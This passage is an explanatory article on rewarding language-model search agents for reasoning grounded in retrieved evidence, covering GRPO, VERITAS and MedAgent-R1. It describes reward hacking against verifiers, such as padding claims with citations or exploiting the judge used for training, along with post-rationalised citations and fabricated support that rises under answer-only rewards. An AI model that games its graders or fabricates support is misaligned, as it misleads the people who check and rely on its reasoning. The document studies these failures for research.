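# Rewarding language model agents for reasoning that matches the evidence, and checking that it does

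## What faithful reasoning means and how a reward can teach it

A language model agent is a language model that acts in steps before it answers. It may query a search engine, open documents or run code, and the results go back into its input for the next step. Between these actions it usually writes reasoning, called the "chain of thought", which Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes as synthetic text that comes before the answer to a complex query. Researchers still dispute how far this text can be trusted to explain why the agent answered as it did, though readers tend to take it that way. Many agents are trained with reinforcement learning, in which a program gives each of the model's attempts a score, called the reward, and an optimiser makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The choice of what to reward can therefore greatly affect the reasoning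 the agent writes.

### One run, four properties

In an invented example, a search agent is asked which of two ferries entered service first, the Alder or the Birch. The agent first writes that it needs two dates. It then queries a search engine, which returns a page from a local museum: "The Alder entered service in 1931, four years before the Birch." The agent writes that the page dates the Alder to 1931 and the Birch to 1935, so the Alder came first. It answers "the Alder".

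The trajectory is the full record of the run, including what the search engine returned. The evidence is whatever documents, tool results and observations the agent had, here the museum page. Real search agents produce similar trajectories. *Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes trajectories made of blocks of reasoning, search queries, retrieved information and a final answer, each between its own tags.

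Four separate things went right in the ferry run. The answer is correct. The claim that the Alder entered service in 1931 is true. The museum page supports that claim, and this property, support from the evidence for each stated claim, is grounding. Finally, the dates that the agent gave as its reason really did produce its answer, which is causal faithfulness. Because all four hold at once in a good run, it is easy to mistake one for another. But each can hold while the other three fail:

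| The one property that holds | What the agent writes | Why the other three fail |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Cites the museum page for "the Alder entered service in 1913" and answers "the Alder" | The date is false and the page gives 1931. The answer came from a loose association in the model's weights. |
| True claim | Remarks, correctly, that a yard in Leith built the Alder, and answers "the Birch" | No retrieved document mentions the yard, and the remark had no influence on the wrong answer. |
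| Grounding | Finds a page with a misprint, repeats its date of 1951 for the Alder, and answers "the Birch" | The date and the answer are wrong, and the model would have answered "the Birch" whatever the page said. |
| Causal faithfulness | Writes, with no source, that the Birch entered service in 1925, and answers "the Birch" | The date is false and unsupported. It is nevertheless what produced the wrong answer. |

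*MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) gives a less artificial example, in which an agent recommends the right cardiovascular drug but justifies it with a 38% reduction in events, when the trial showed 14%. The answer is correct, but the justification is neither true nor grounded. A justification can also be grounded without being true. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) reports that when the system GopherCite was asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Human raters marked the answer as supported.

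Grounding without causal faithfulness is harder to spot, because nothing in the output looks wrong. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model asked for the capital of Germany. A model with "Berlin" already stored in its weights can answer from there, then find a document that agrees and cite it. Its output would be identical to that of a model that took "Berlin" from the document. Wallat and colleagues call the first behaviour post-rationalisation. They define a citation as faithful only if the cited document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. This definition makes support part of faithfulness, but the two are better kept separate, because a stated reason can be the real cause of an answer and still have no support, as the last row of the table shows.

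The two properties also need different checks. A reader can check grounding by comparing the claim with the evidence, but can't establish causal faithfulness by reading alone. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. They argue that human judgement measures plausibility, because people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. The same worry applies to a model that grades the text by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect strict faithfulness to be unattainable, and call for measures of how faithful an explanation is.

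Intervention provides evidence about causal faithfulness: researchers change something, run the model again, and see how the output differs. Wallat and colleagues copied short statements from a model's cited answers into other documents and asked the same questions again. In the worst condition, the model cited the altered document 57% of the time. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model and used a control to subtract citations that the planted words did not cause. The resulting rate was between 9% and 15% on three question sets built on Wikipedia, and 3% on one built on other web text. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. After the researchers pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer and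 cited the summary.

Khan and Bhuyan concede that the doctored passage does contain the planted words, so citing it might count as following the instruction to answer from the passages. The test is good evidence that citations follow matching words, but weaker evidence about where the answers came from.

### From a score to an update

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to its next outputs. In each round of training, the policy attempts the same question several times, with some randomness so that the trajectories differ. A program gives each trajectory a reward, and the training code computes its advantage, which is how far the reward is above or below some baseline. The optimiser then adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens (word fragments) in trajectories with a positive advantage more probable and those in trajectories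 with a negative advantage less probable. The next round uses the updated policy.

Methods differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. An older method, PPO, trains a second model to estimate it, often one about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which drops the second model and compares the attempts with one another. For a group with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

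$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Two further terms keep training stable: a clip that limits the effect of large changes in probability, and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

Suppose the policy attempts the ferry question four times. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so here it is 1 for "the Alder" and 0 for "the Birch". A process reward depends on the reasoning or actions along the way. The last two columns below add a process reward of one point for a trajectory if the museum page supports its claims.

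| Run | Reasoning | Answer | Outcome reward | Advantage | Outcome plus grounding | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reports the page accurately | Alder | 1 | +1 | 2 | +1.41 |
| B | Invents a date and cites the page | Alder | 1 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | Reports the page accurately, then slips | Birch | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | Invents a date and cites the page | Birch | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |

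With the outcome reward, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so the update makes the accurate report in run A and the invented date in run B more probable, and the accurate report in run C less probable. With the grounding point included, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71. Run B then has an advantage of zero, so its reward no longer makes the invented date more or less probable. Run B's lucky guess now scores the same as run C's honest mistake, and whether it should is a design choice.

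A process reward can also score individual steps instead of giving one number per run. In the version *DeepSeekMath* describes, a model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end at or after it. A bad step can then lower the advantage of the tokens that led to it without penalising good steps that come later.

Now suppose all four runs answer "the Alder". Each reward is 1, so the mean is 1 and every advantage is zero. Only the penalty for drifting then contributes to the update. Four wrong answers have the same effect. If the policy is right with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, all $G$ attempts in a group receive the same reward with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For groups of four, that is one group in eight when $p$ is 0.5, and about two in three when $p$ is 0.9.

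This problem occurs in practice. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, logged 800 groups of four attempts during one training run on school mathematics problems. 69% of the groups gave no signal, in most cases because every attempt was wrong. Increasing the group size to eight raised final accuracy from 28.4% to 81.7%. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) describes the same problem in agents that call tools, under the name "zero-variance prompts".

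For grounding, the all-correct group is the interesting one. Imagine that all four runs answer "the Alder" but only one reports the page accurately. The outcome reward gives no reason to prefer it. Add the grounding point and the rewards become 2, 1, 1 and 1, with advantages of +1.73 for the grounded run and −0.58 for each of the others. (The +1.73 is larger than anything in the table because the rewards vary less and the formula divides by their spread. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out this side effect: GRPO gives extra weight to questions that the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong.)

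### What a reward on the answer leaves out

An outcome reward depends only on the answer, so two trajectories with the same answer get the same reward, whatever else they contain. Neither more data nor a more accurate answer checker fixes this problem.

Still, outcome rewards are easy to compute and can work very well. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero using only rules that checked accuracy and format. Outcome rewards arguably also teach the use of evidence indirectly. If an agent can only be right by finding the relevant document, then rewarding right answers rewards finding it.

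The premise seems to hold on hard questions. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) examines 366 questions on which some agents retrieved the key evidence and others did not. Agents that retrieved it answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that missed it, so agents rarely succeeded through luck or stored knowledge. By contrast, a coin toss would answer the ferry question correctly half the time. How much an outcome reward teaches about finding evidence therefore depends on the training questions.

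Grounding also requires an agent to use the documents it finds. The agent with the 38% figure had retrieved a guideline but then wrote down a number from somewhere else. Khan and Bhuyan tested whether rewards for correct answers indirectly make citations more faithful. They compared three search agents trained with such rewards with the model from which all three started. None cited detectably more faithfully than that model, and one did slightly worse on one set of questions. Their design would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points, but not one of two or three. They also gave the agents five fixed passages instead of letting them search, so a benefit that appears only during live search remains possible. Chen and colleagues, who did let their agent search, found that an outcome reward made fabrication more common.

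### Verifiers, and how a policy can game them

Computing a process reward requires a verifier, which is any program or model that scores a trajectory or a claim, in training or in use. The simplest verifier compares the final answer with a reference answer, which is enough for an outcome reward.

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether the second follows from the first, a task called natural language inference (NLI). Given the museum's sentence, a good entailment model assigns a high probability to "the Alder is older in service than the Birch" and a low one to "the Alder entered service in 1913". A judge model is a general language model prompted to grade another model's output. It can handle less narrowly defined questions, such as whether the reasoning ignored a relevant document, but its grades depend on how the prompt is worded.

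Other verifiers are more specialised. An energy model is a learned function that gives each candidate one number, low when its parts fit together and high when they do not. A proof checker accepts a conclusion only if it follows by fixed rules from stated premises, so a person or program must first translate the claim into a formal language. A causal test alters the evidence or the reasoning and reruns the agent, and it is the only one of all these verifiers that directly checks causal faithfulness.

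Verifiers make mistakes, which can lead to reward hacking, where training raises the measured reward while the thing it was meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. This can happen without any intention to cheat. The policy produces many varied trajectories, the optimiser reinforces whichever score highest, and some of those score highly because the verifier is wrong about them. For example, if a claim counts as grounded when any one of its citations supports it, an agent can retrieve many documents and attach several to every claim, which improves the odds that one of them passes. Chen and colleagues anticipate this and apply a small penalty for each search. An agent could also fill its reasoning with safe remarks, such as that the Alder is a ferry, which any page about the Alder will support.

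### WebGPT and GopherCite

Two projects from 2021 and 2022 used human preferences to train models to support their answers with sources. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only browser with commands to search, follow links and quote passages. The model then wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted. The team collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, and trained a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer.

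The answers included references because deciding whether a set of sources supports a claim is much easier than deciding whether an arbitrary claim is true, and labellers agree more often about it. The best version sampled 64 answers and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues acknowledged that the scheme encourages a model to cherry-pick references that labellers will find convincing, even where those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They also warned that training can easily over-optimise a reward model, which is reward hacking against a learned stand-in for human judgement.

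DeepMind had raters judge separately whether an answer from GopherCite, its 280-billion-parameter system, was a plausible reply and whether the accompanying quotation supported it. A constraint on the model's output ensured that quotations were verbatim. The best versions gave plausible and supported answers to 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that called for explanations. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions and the source of the Red Bull answer, 59% of answers were plausible and supported, but only 22% were truthful and informative.

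GopherCite's output format also matters for causal faithfulness, because the model writes its answer before the quotation. The source document was already in the input and may well have shaped the answer, but the quotation cannot have. Menick and colleagues say that their training pushes the answer and evidence to agree, but does not try to guarantee that the model made the claim because of the evidence.

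## VERITAS: rewarding a search agent for using what it retrieves

GopherCite wrote its answer first and its quotation afterwards. Most search agents instead read what they have retrieved, write a thought about it, and then search again or answer. Training can therefore check whether each step follows from the one before. VERITAS, which Xu and colleagues developed mainly at Amazon, makes two of these checks and adds a small reward when the agent passes them. The team released a first version in October 2025 and published a revised one, with more agents and a newer judge model, in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in May 2026.

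VERITAS builds on Search-R1, a search agent with a pure outcome reward. The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches a reference answer after minor changes such as lower-casing, and 0 otherwise.

### Three links and how to measure them

Xu and colleagues define three links in a search agent's trajectory:

| Link | What should hold | Measured with |
|---|---|---|
| Thought to query | The query follows directly from a gap in its knowledge that the agent has just identified | An entailment model and a judge model |
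| Information to thought | The thought after a retrieved passage is a valid summary, synthesis or deduction from it | A judge model |
| Thought to answer | The last thought entails the answer | A substring match and an entailment model |

All three hold in the ferry run, where the agent searched for the dates it had said it needed, reported them accurately and answered accordingly.

A thought rarely entails a query in the strict sense, even when the query is sensible, so Xu and colleagues backed up the entailment model with a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Natural Questions, a set of everyday factual questions, the two agreed about 94.7% of Search-R1's queries. That figure is misleadingly high because nearly all the queries passed, and two careless graders who passed almost everything would also agree most of the time. The kappa statistic corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1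 for perfect agreement. Here it was only 0.058, so although both tools failed few queries, they hardly agreed on which ones were bad.

For the information-to-thought link, the judge alone gives a yes or a no, because this check requires deciding whether the thought made sensible use of several passages at once. For the thought-to-answer link, Xu and colleagues used a substring match, which checks whether the text of the answer appears in the last thought. They chose this over the entailment model because answers in these datasets are often a bare name or date, and the model often failed to detect entailment even when thought and answer plainly matched. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one article, the substring match passed 77% of Search-R1's answers and the entailment model passed 46%.

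Xu and colleagues call all three properties "faithfulness", but none of the measures tests causal faithfulness, because none involves changing the evidence and rerunning the agent. The information-to-thought score is the closest to grounding, and the thought-to-answer score measures whether the agent's answer agrees with its own written reasoning.

### Searching and then ignoring the results

The team applied these measures to published versions of Search-R1 and of two other agents, ReSearch and DeSA. These are the HotpotQA scores for the versions with seven billion parameters, with Claude as the judge for the first two links and the substring match for the third:

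| Agent | Exact match | Thought to query | Information to thought | Thought to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0.433 | 0.817 | 0.564 | 0.774 |
| Search-R1 with format reward | 0.436 | 0.827 | 0.236 | 0.122 |
| ReSearch (base version) | 0.406 | 0.808 | 0.586 | 0.912 |
| DeSA | 0.424 | 0.256 | 0.160 | 0.485 |

Search-R1's queries mostly followed from its thoughts, but the judge rejected more than two in five of the thoughts that came after a search. In one trajectory, the agent was asked what title Louisa Goldman's husband held. The search returned a biography of the banker Walter Sachs, which named his parents as Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman. The agent wrote that there was no information about Goldman's husband, repeated the query, and answered "partner", which is how the biography describes Walter.

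These exact scores deserve little weight. In the first version of the paper, which used the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the scorer, the same agent got 0.673 on HotpotQA. Comparing agents under the same scorer is safer.

DeSA did far worse than the others. Xu and colleagues count it among the agents trained on outcomes, but it is a poor example because only the second of its two training stages rewards the final answer. The first gives a reward of 1 whenever a correct answer appears anywhere in the retrieved text. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, added this stage because they had found that agents with a pure outcome reward often skipped searching, repeated their queries or sent malformed ones. In their three-billion-parameter model, 7.0% of trajectories had such faults after two-stage training, compared with 23.4% under the outcome reward alone. But an agent can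 earn the full first-stage reward without writing anything about what it found. That may be why DeSA so rarely engages with the results in its thoughts, though neither team tested this explanation.

*Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) makes the related argument that rewarding steps that bring the agent closer to the right answer weakens its use of outside evidence and leaves it prone to confirmation bias. It proposes a reward similar to the one in VERITAS, given for using retrieved evidence at intermediate steps.

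The most striking row in the table is Search-R1 with a format reward. A search runs only if the agent puts its query between the right tags, so Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, tried paying for correct formatting as well as correct answers:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{right answer, right format} \\ 1-\lambda & \text{right answer, wrong format} \\ \lambda & \text{wrong answer, right format} \\ 0 & \text{wrong answer, wrong format} \end{cases}$$

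For the seven-billion-parameter models, $\lambda$ was 0.4, so a wrong answer in a correctly formatted trajectory still received a reward of 0.4. The format reward can help weaker models a lot. With PPO, it raised a three-billion-parameter base model's average exact match over seven datasets from 0.303 to 0.389. For the larger model that VERITAS builds on, it barely changed accuracy (0.431 to 0.434).

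It changed the reasoning a great deal. The information-to-thought score on HotpotQA was less than half that of plain Search-R1, and the thought-to-answer score fell from 0.774 to 0.122. When Xu and colleagues read the trajectories, they found that the agent often responded to a page of results by merely restating what it needed to know, then searching again. It tended to do this until it ran out of permitted searches and had to answer. In one case, its final thought was only that it needed to find out who got the first Nobel Prize in Physics, and it then answered Wilhelm Röntgen. That is correct, and the agent may well have taken it from the retrieved pages, but a reader cannot tell whether it did.

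The format check is a plausible cause because it depends on the tags and not on the text between them. But the exact-match reward also doesn't depend on the content of the thoughts, and the comparison uses only one trained agent of each kind.

### A large reward for the answer and two small bonuses

VERITAS adds two terms to Search-R1's reward:

$$R = 1.0\,R_{\text{exact match}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{information-to-thought}} + 0.02\,R_{\text{thought-to-answer}}$$

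If each score lies between 0 and 1, a right answer with the worst possible reasoning receives a reward of 1.0, and a wrong answer with flawless reasoning receives 0.07. The bonuses can therefore change the ranking only among trajectories whose answers are equally correct. Chen and colleagues use a harsher method, a gate that withholds credit for a right answer when its support is fabricated. Xu and colleagues chose the weights by experiment and found that accuracy fell when they raised both above 0.05.

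The effect of these small weights also depends on the training algorithm. VERITAS uses PPO, so a bonus of 0.05 stays small beside the 1.0 for a right answer. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within a group, so four correct answers with rewards of 1.05, 1, 1 and 1 would get the same advantages as if the bonus had been a full point. With the same weights, GRPO would therefore make the faithfulness reward much stronger on questions that the agent always gets right.

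The general formula has a third bonus, for the thought-to-query link, but Xu and colleagues set its weight to zero. They reasoned that the agents already scored well on it, that Search-R1 habitually stated what it needed before searching for it, and that dropping the term saved computation. This is sensible for Search-R1. But their claim that every agent they evaluated scored highly is wrong on their own figures. DeSA scored 0.256 on HotpotQA, which is a good reason to restore the term when applying the method to DeSA.

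### Distilling the judge

Training requires millions of verdicts on the information-to-thought link, and asking Claude for each one would be slow and expensive, so Xu and colleagues trained a smaller model to reproduce Claude's verdicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet labeled 27,000 examples from Search-R1's trajectories on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. They fine-tuned an open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on 24,000 of these and kept 3,000 for testing. Fine-tuning raised the model's agreement with Claude's labels from 75.3% to 89.9% (kappa 0.797).

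It had little room to do better, because Claude's labels are not fully repeatable. When the team gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same prompts again, 92.0% of its labels matched the earlier ones, even at the setting that is supposed to remove randomness.

The distilled model could agree with Claude and still be wrong. One author labelled 100 examples by hand, and the distilled model matched 91 of these labels, compared with 85 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 87 for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the distilled model is a reliable proxy. The result is encouraging, but a difference of six examples is too small to show that the distilled model is better than its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The labels also came from a single member of the team, so they are not a very independent standard.

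### Results on seven datasets

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on Natural Questions and HotpotQA and tested it on those two and five other sets of questions. All the agents searched the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia. These are averages over the seven datasets:

| Training reward | Exact match | Information to thought | Thought to query | Thought to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match only (Search-R1) | 0.431 | 0.608 | 0.846 | 0.808 |
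| With information-to-thought bonus | 0.447 | 0.697 | 0.842 | 0.869 |
| With thought-to-answer bonus | 0.439 | 0.652 | 0.860 | 0.865 |
| With both bonuses | 0.445 | 0.693 | 0.856 | 0.870 |

The information-to-thought bonus accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Used alone, it gives the highest accuracy, and it raises the thought-to-answer score as much as rewarding that score directly does. Xu and colleagues describe the main gain in faithfulness as "around 14%", which is relative to the starting score and equals nine percentage points in absolute terms.

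The gain in accuracy is small but probably real. The agent with the information-to-thought bonus beat Search-R1 on all seven datasets, and the difference was statistically significant in a test that treated each dataset as one paired comparison. That test doesn't measure variation between training runs, so Xu and colleagues repeated the run three times, with average scores of 0.442, 0.446 and 0.445. All three are slightly below the published 0.447 but at least 0.011 above the baseline's 0.431. The baseline score comes from a single published model, so it is unknown how much it would change with a second training run.

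The claim that better use of evidence improved the answers is more doubtful. If it were true, accuracy should rise most where the information-to-thought score rises most. On Natural Questions, that score rose by 17 points and accuracy by less than half a point. On 2WikiMultihopQA, another set of questions that combine several facts, accuracy rose more than on any other dataset (0.381 to 0.423), while the information-to-thought score barely moved (0.349 to 0.354). The format reward produced most of the same accuracy gain there, reaching 0.413, even though its information-to-thought score fell to 0.190. The gain on that dataset therefore did not come from a visible improvement in how the agent discussed its evidence.

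### Starting the bonuses late

In early experiments, Xu and colleagues applied the bonuses from the first training step. Faithfulness rose substantially, but accuracy fell slightly below Search-R1's. They then delayed the bonuses. Both have zero weight for the first epoch (one pass through the training questions). Their weights rise linearly over the next half epoch and then stay at full strength.

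To see what the delay contributes, the team compared two agents with only the information-to-thought bonus:

| Schedule | Exact match | Information to thought |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus from the start | 0.433 | 0.766 |
| Delayed bonus | 0.447 | 0.697 |

Xu and colleagues interpret the first row as reward hacking, meaning that the policy learned to exploit the faithfulness reward and its answers suffered. But reward hacking would require the faithfulness score to rise without the agent making better use of its evidence, and exact match can't show that because it only measures whether the final answer is correct. The table would look the same if training had made the undelayed agent engage more carefully with what it retrieved but left it slightly worse at finding the right answer.

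Several details fit this plainer trade-off at least as well. The undelayed agent was no less accurate than Search-R1 (0.433 against 0.431), and its measured faithfulness was 16 points higher. On 2WikiMultihopQA it beat the delayed agent on both measures, with an exact match of 0.429 against 0.423 and an information-to-thought score of 0.595 against 0.354. More than half of the gap in average accuracy between the delayed and undelayed agents comes from one dataset, Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions. The undelayed agent got 50 of them right and the delayed agent 57. Without Bamboogle, the gap shrinks from 1.4 points to 0.7.

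The training curves show that when the bonus was in place from the start, the policy's outputs became less varied and it stayed closer to the original model. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that it explored too little. That could plausibly explain the lost accuracy without any hacking, since a policy can settle too early on one style of reasoning even if the verifier never makes a mistake. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to grade the thoughts of the agent that had the bonus from the start with a scorer that wasn't used in its training, or repeat the comparison on a task where the verifier's errors are known.

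### One scorer for training and evaluation

The main faithfulness result needs the same independent check, because the distilled model both supplied the training reward and graded the trained agents. Xu and colleagues point out that a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the existing agents in their diagnosis. The diagnosis therefore avoids this problem, but the gain from 0.608 to 0.697 was still measured by the model that the policy had been trained against. If the policy had learned to exploit that model's errors, its score would rise even if its reasoning were no more faithful.

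The human check does not rule this out, because the distilled model's training trajectories and the test examples both came from the original Search-R1. The model's verdicts can differ from Claude's when an agent writes differently. For a version of ReSearch built on an instruction-tuned model, it gave an information-to-thought score of 0.485 on HotpotQA, while Claude gave 0.567.

The averages over the seven datasets provide some better evidence. The agent with only the thought-to-answer bonus never received any reward from the distilled model, so it had no opportunity to learn to exploit that scorer. Its information-to-thought score still rose from 0.608 to 0.652, half of the headline gain. Likewise, the agent with only the information-to-thought bonus improved on the substring match, which was not part of its reward. So the agents' writing did change in a way that both measures detect.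 Their thoughts may simply repeat more of the retrieved text, which would raise both scores.

Whether repetition counts as use depends on what the judge has to decide. Xu and colleagues define the link in terms of valid synthesis and deduction, but their prompt has the judge check only whether the reasoning "considers" the retrieved information. In the thought about Louisa Goldman, the agent did consider it, describing the search results and noting that they were mostly about Walter Sachs, but then missed the father's name. Xu and colleagues present this as a failure, yet a judge that took the prompt literally could pass it. *SOAR* (2026), a later reward for search agents, uses a stricter prompt that has the judge check whether the reasoning or the answer "actually depend on facts" in the retrieved text. A judge that reads only the trajectory still has to infer that dependence from the wording.

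The substring match is an even weaker test. Any sensible thought about the ferry question names both ferries, so either answer passes. An agent could write that the Alder is older than the Birch, answer "the Birch", and receive the full thought-to-answer bonus. The match also rejects answers that the thought supports. If the question were when the Alder entered service, a thought that the Birch began service in 1935, four years after the Alder, would support the answer "1931" without containing it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure misses paraphrases and inferences, but they also call it precise, which is wrong for questions that compare two named things.

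## MedAgent-R1: no credit for a right answer with fabricated support

VERITAS weights its bonuses so lightly that a right answer always earns more reward than a wrong one, however poor the reasoning. Chen and colleagues were much stricter with MedAgent-R1, a medical search agent they described in August 2026. The agent gets no credit for a right answer if any claim in its evidence summary fails a check against the source it cites. They also avoided the main weakness of the VERITAS results by grading the finished agents with a different model from the one that supplied the reward.

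### Three versions of one model

MedAgent-R1 can search clinical guidelines and drug labels, a database of medical concepts, and research abstracts from PubMed. After up to eight searches, it writes a short summary of the evidence and then gives its answer. Each claim in the summary should cite a numbered search result.

The team first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 38,000 example trajectories, which GPT-4o had planned and a larger Qwen model had carried out. They kept only trajectories that reached the right answer and whose claims had an average entailment score above 0.65, so the agent started out with fairly well-grounded habits. From there they trained it with GRPO, at eight attempts per question, using either an outcome reward or their full reward:

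| Training | Accuracy | Fabrication rate | Evidence completeness (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 65.1 |
| Then outcome reward | 74.6% | 31.8% | 58.7 |
| Then full reward | 75.1% | 4.7% | 82.6 |

Accuracy is the average over four sets of medical questions. The outcome reward raised accuracy by five points but nearly doubled the fabrication rate, a pattern that Chen and colleagues call "confident hallucination". The full reward brought fabrication well below its starting level. Accuracy was half a point higher than with the outcome reward, but that difference is about the size of the variation between runs, so a cautious conclusion is that the stricter reward did not reduce accuracy. A 14-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with fabrication rates of 15.2% at the start, 30.5% with the outcome reward and 4.3% with the full reward.

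The comparison is valuable because only the reward differs between the last two rows. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared models before and after ordinary post-training and found that fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. Naboulsi could not say whether the reward caused the increase, because that would take an experiment that changes the reward during training. Chen and colleagues ran such an experiment, though with a broader definition of fabrication.

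### What counts as fabrication

The last two columns of the table come from MedFaith-Eval, a benchmark the team built from 800 of the test questions. For each question, three physicians read a shared pool of documents and listed the claims a faithful summary should contain. Evidence completeness is an F1 score, which combines the share of the agent's claims that match this list with the share of the list the agent covers. For the fabrication rate, GPT-5.5 checks whether each claim has at least one citation that supports it. A claim with no citation counts as fabricated.

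Two physicians checked GPT-5.5's verdicts on 300 cited claims and agreed with 91.3% of them. Most disagreements involved small inferences, such as whether a drug label that advises against use when a measure of kidney function is below 30 supports the claim that a patient at 72 needs no dose adjustment. The physicians accepted 82% of such inferences and GPT-5.5 accepted 68%, so the measure somewhat underrates agents that reason from a source instead of paraphrasing it.

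The physicians put fabrication at 29.9% for the outcome-only agent and 5.2% for the full agent, very close to the automated figures. That is a little odd given how the sample was drawn. It deliberately overrepresented claims that GPT-5.5 had rejected, which should have raised the rates, and left out uncited claims, which should have lowered them. Chen and colleagues sensibly treat the check as confirming only the direction and rough size of the gap. A second judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 32.5% and 5.2% on the full benchmark.

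It is unclear how much of the 31.8% comes from false citations and how much from missing ones. The difference matters because a reader can see that a citation is missing but has to open the source to discover that it is false. Across the models in the study, the share of claims with any citation ranged from 72% to 98%. If the outcome-only agent was the one at 72%, missing citations would account for 28 of its 31.8 points. The study's example of the cardiovascular drug empagliflozin fits this reading. Of the three claims in its summary, the outcome-only agent cited a guideline for the first and nothing for the other two, including the 38% figure that it attached to the wrong outcome.

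It may also explain why Khan and Bhuyan found no comparable damage in three agents trained mainly on correct answers. They discarded any answer containing a sentence without its single required citation. An agent that had stopped citing would therefore have lost more answers, but its remaining answers would have looked no less faithful. Their agents also worked from fixed passages, whereas Chen and colleagues' explanation for the rise in fabrication depends on the agent doing its own searching.

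### The dual-control problem

A search agent controls both the evidence it retrieves and what it writes, whereas a model summarising a supplied document controls only what it writes. Chen and colleagues call this the "dual-control" problem, because the agent can often earn a reward aimed at one of these behaviours by changing the other. If the reward only checks claims against what the agent retrieved, the agent can retrieve more and pad its claims with citations. If the reward penalises unsupported claims only when there is evidence to contradict them, the agent can avoid the penalty by searching less.

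An outcome reward constrains neither half. A 7B model already knows the answers to many medical exam questions, and answering from memory with a plausible summary on top is easier than finding and reading the right trial. The full reward therefore has a separate term for each of the shortcuts:

$$R = g\,r_{\text{acc}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{valid}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{faith}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{concise}}$$

The accuracy term $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. MedAgent-R1 multiplies this term by the gate $g$, which is 1 if the faithfulness score $r_{\text{faith}}$ is positive and 0 otherwise.

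To compute $r_{\text{faith}}$, an entailment model estimates the probability that each of a claim's citations supports it. The claim's score is the highest of these probabilities, or zero if it has no citations. If every claim scores above 0.7, $r_{\text{faith}}$ is the average score. Otherwise, it is −0.5 for the whole trajectory. Each claim has to pass the threshold because an average can hide a fabrication. For example, scores of 0.90, 0.40 and 0.95 average 0.75, which is above the threshold.

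The validity term $r_{\text{valid}}$ is the share of searches that return something reasonably similar to the query, and it is zero if the agent never searches. An agent that skips searching also has nothing to cite, so it fails the gate. The term $r_{\text{concise}}$ subtracts one eighth for each search. After weighting, each search lowers the reward by only 0.0125, compared with a full point for a right answer.

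### What the ordering teaches

Take a trajectory with a right answer, three claims that score 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, relevant results from every search, and $r_{\text{concise}} = -0.3$, roughly the cost of two or three searches. The claims average 0.883, so

$$R = 1 + 0.2 + 0.5(0.883) - 0.03 \approx 1.61$$

Now let the second claim fall to 0.40. The faithfulness score becomes −0.5, the gate closes, and

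$$R = 0 + 0.2 - 0.25 - 0.03 = -0.08$$

Without the gate, the same trajectory would earn 0.92. A wrong answer with the original three claims earns 0.61 either way. If a group of four attempts contained one of each kind, GRPO would give these advantages:

| Answer | Claims | Reward with gate | Advantage | Reward without gate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | All pass | 1.61 | +1.58 | 1.61 | +1.39 |
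| Right | One fails | −0.08 | −0.86 | 0.92 | +0.25 |
| Wrong | All pass | 0.61 | +0.14 | 0.61 | −0.25 |
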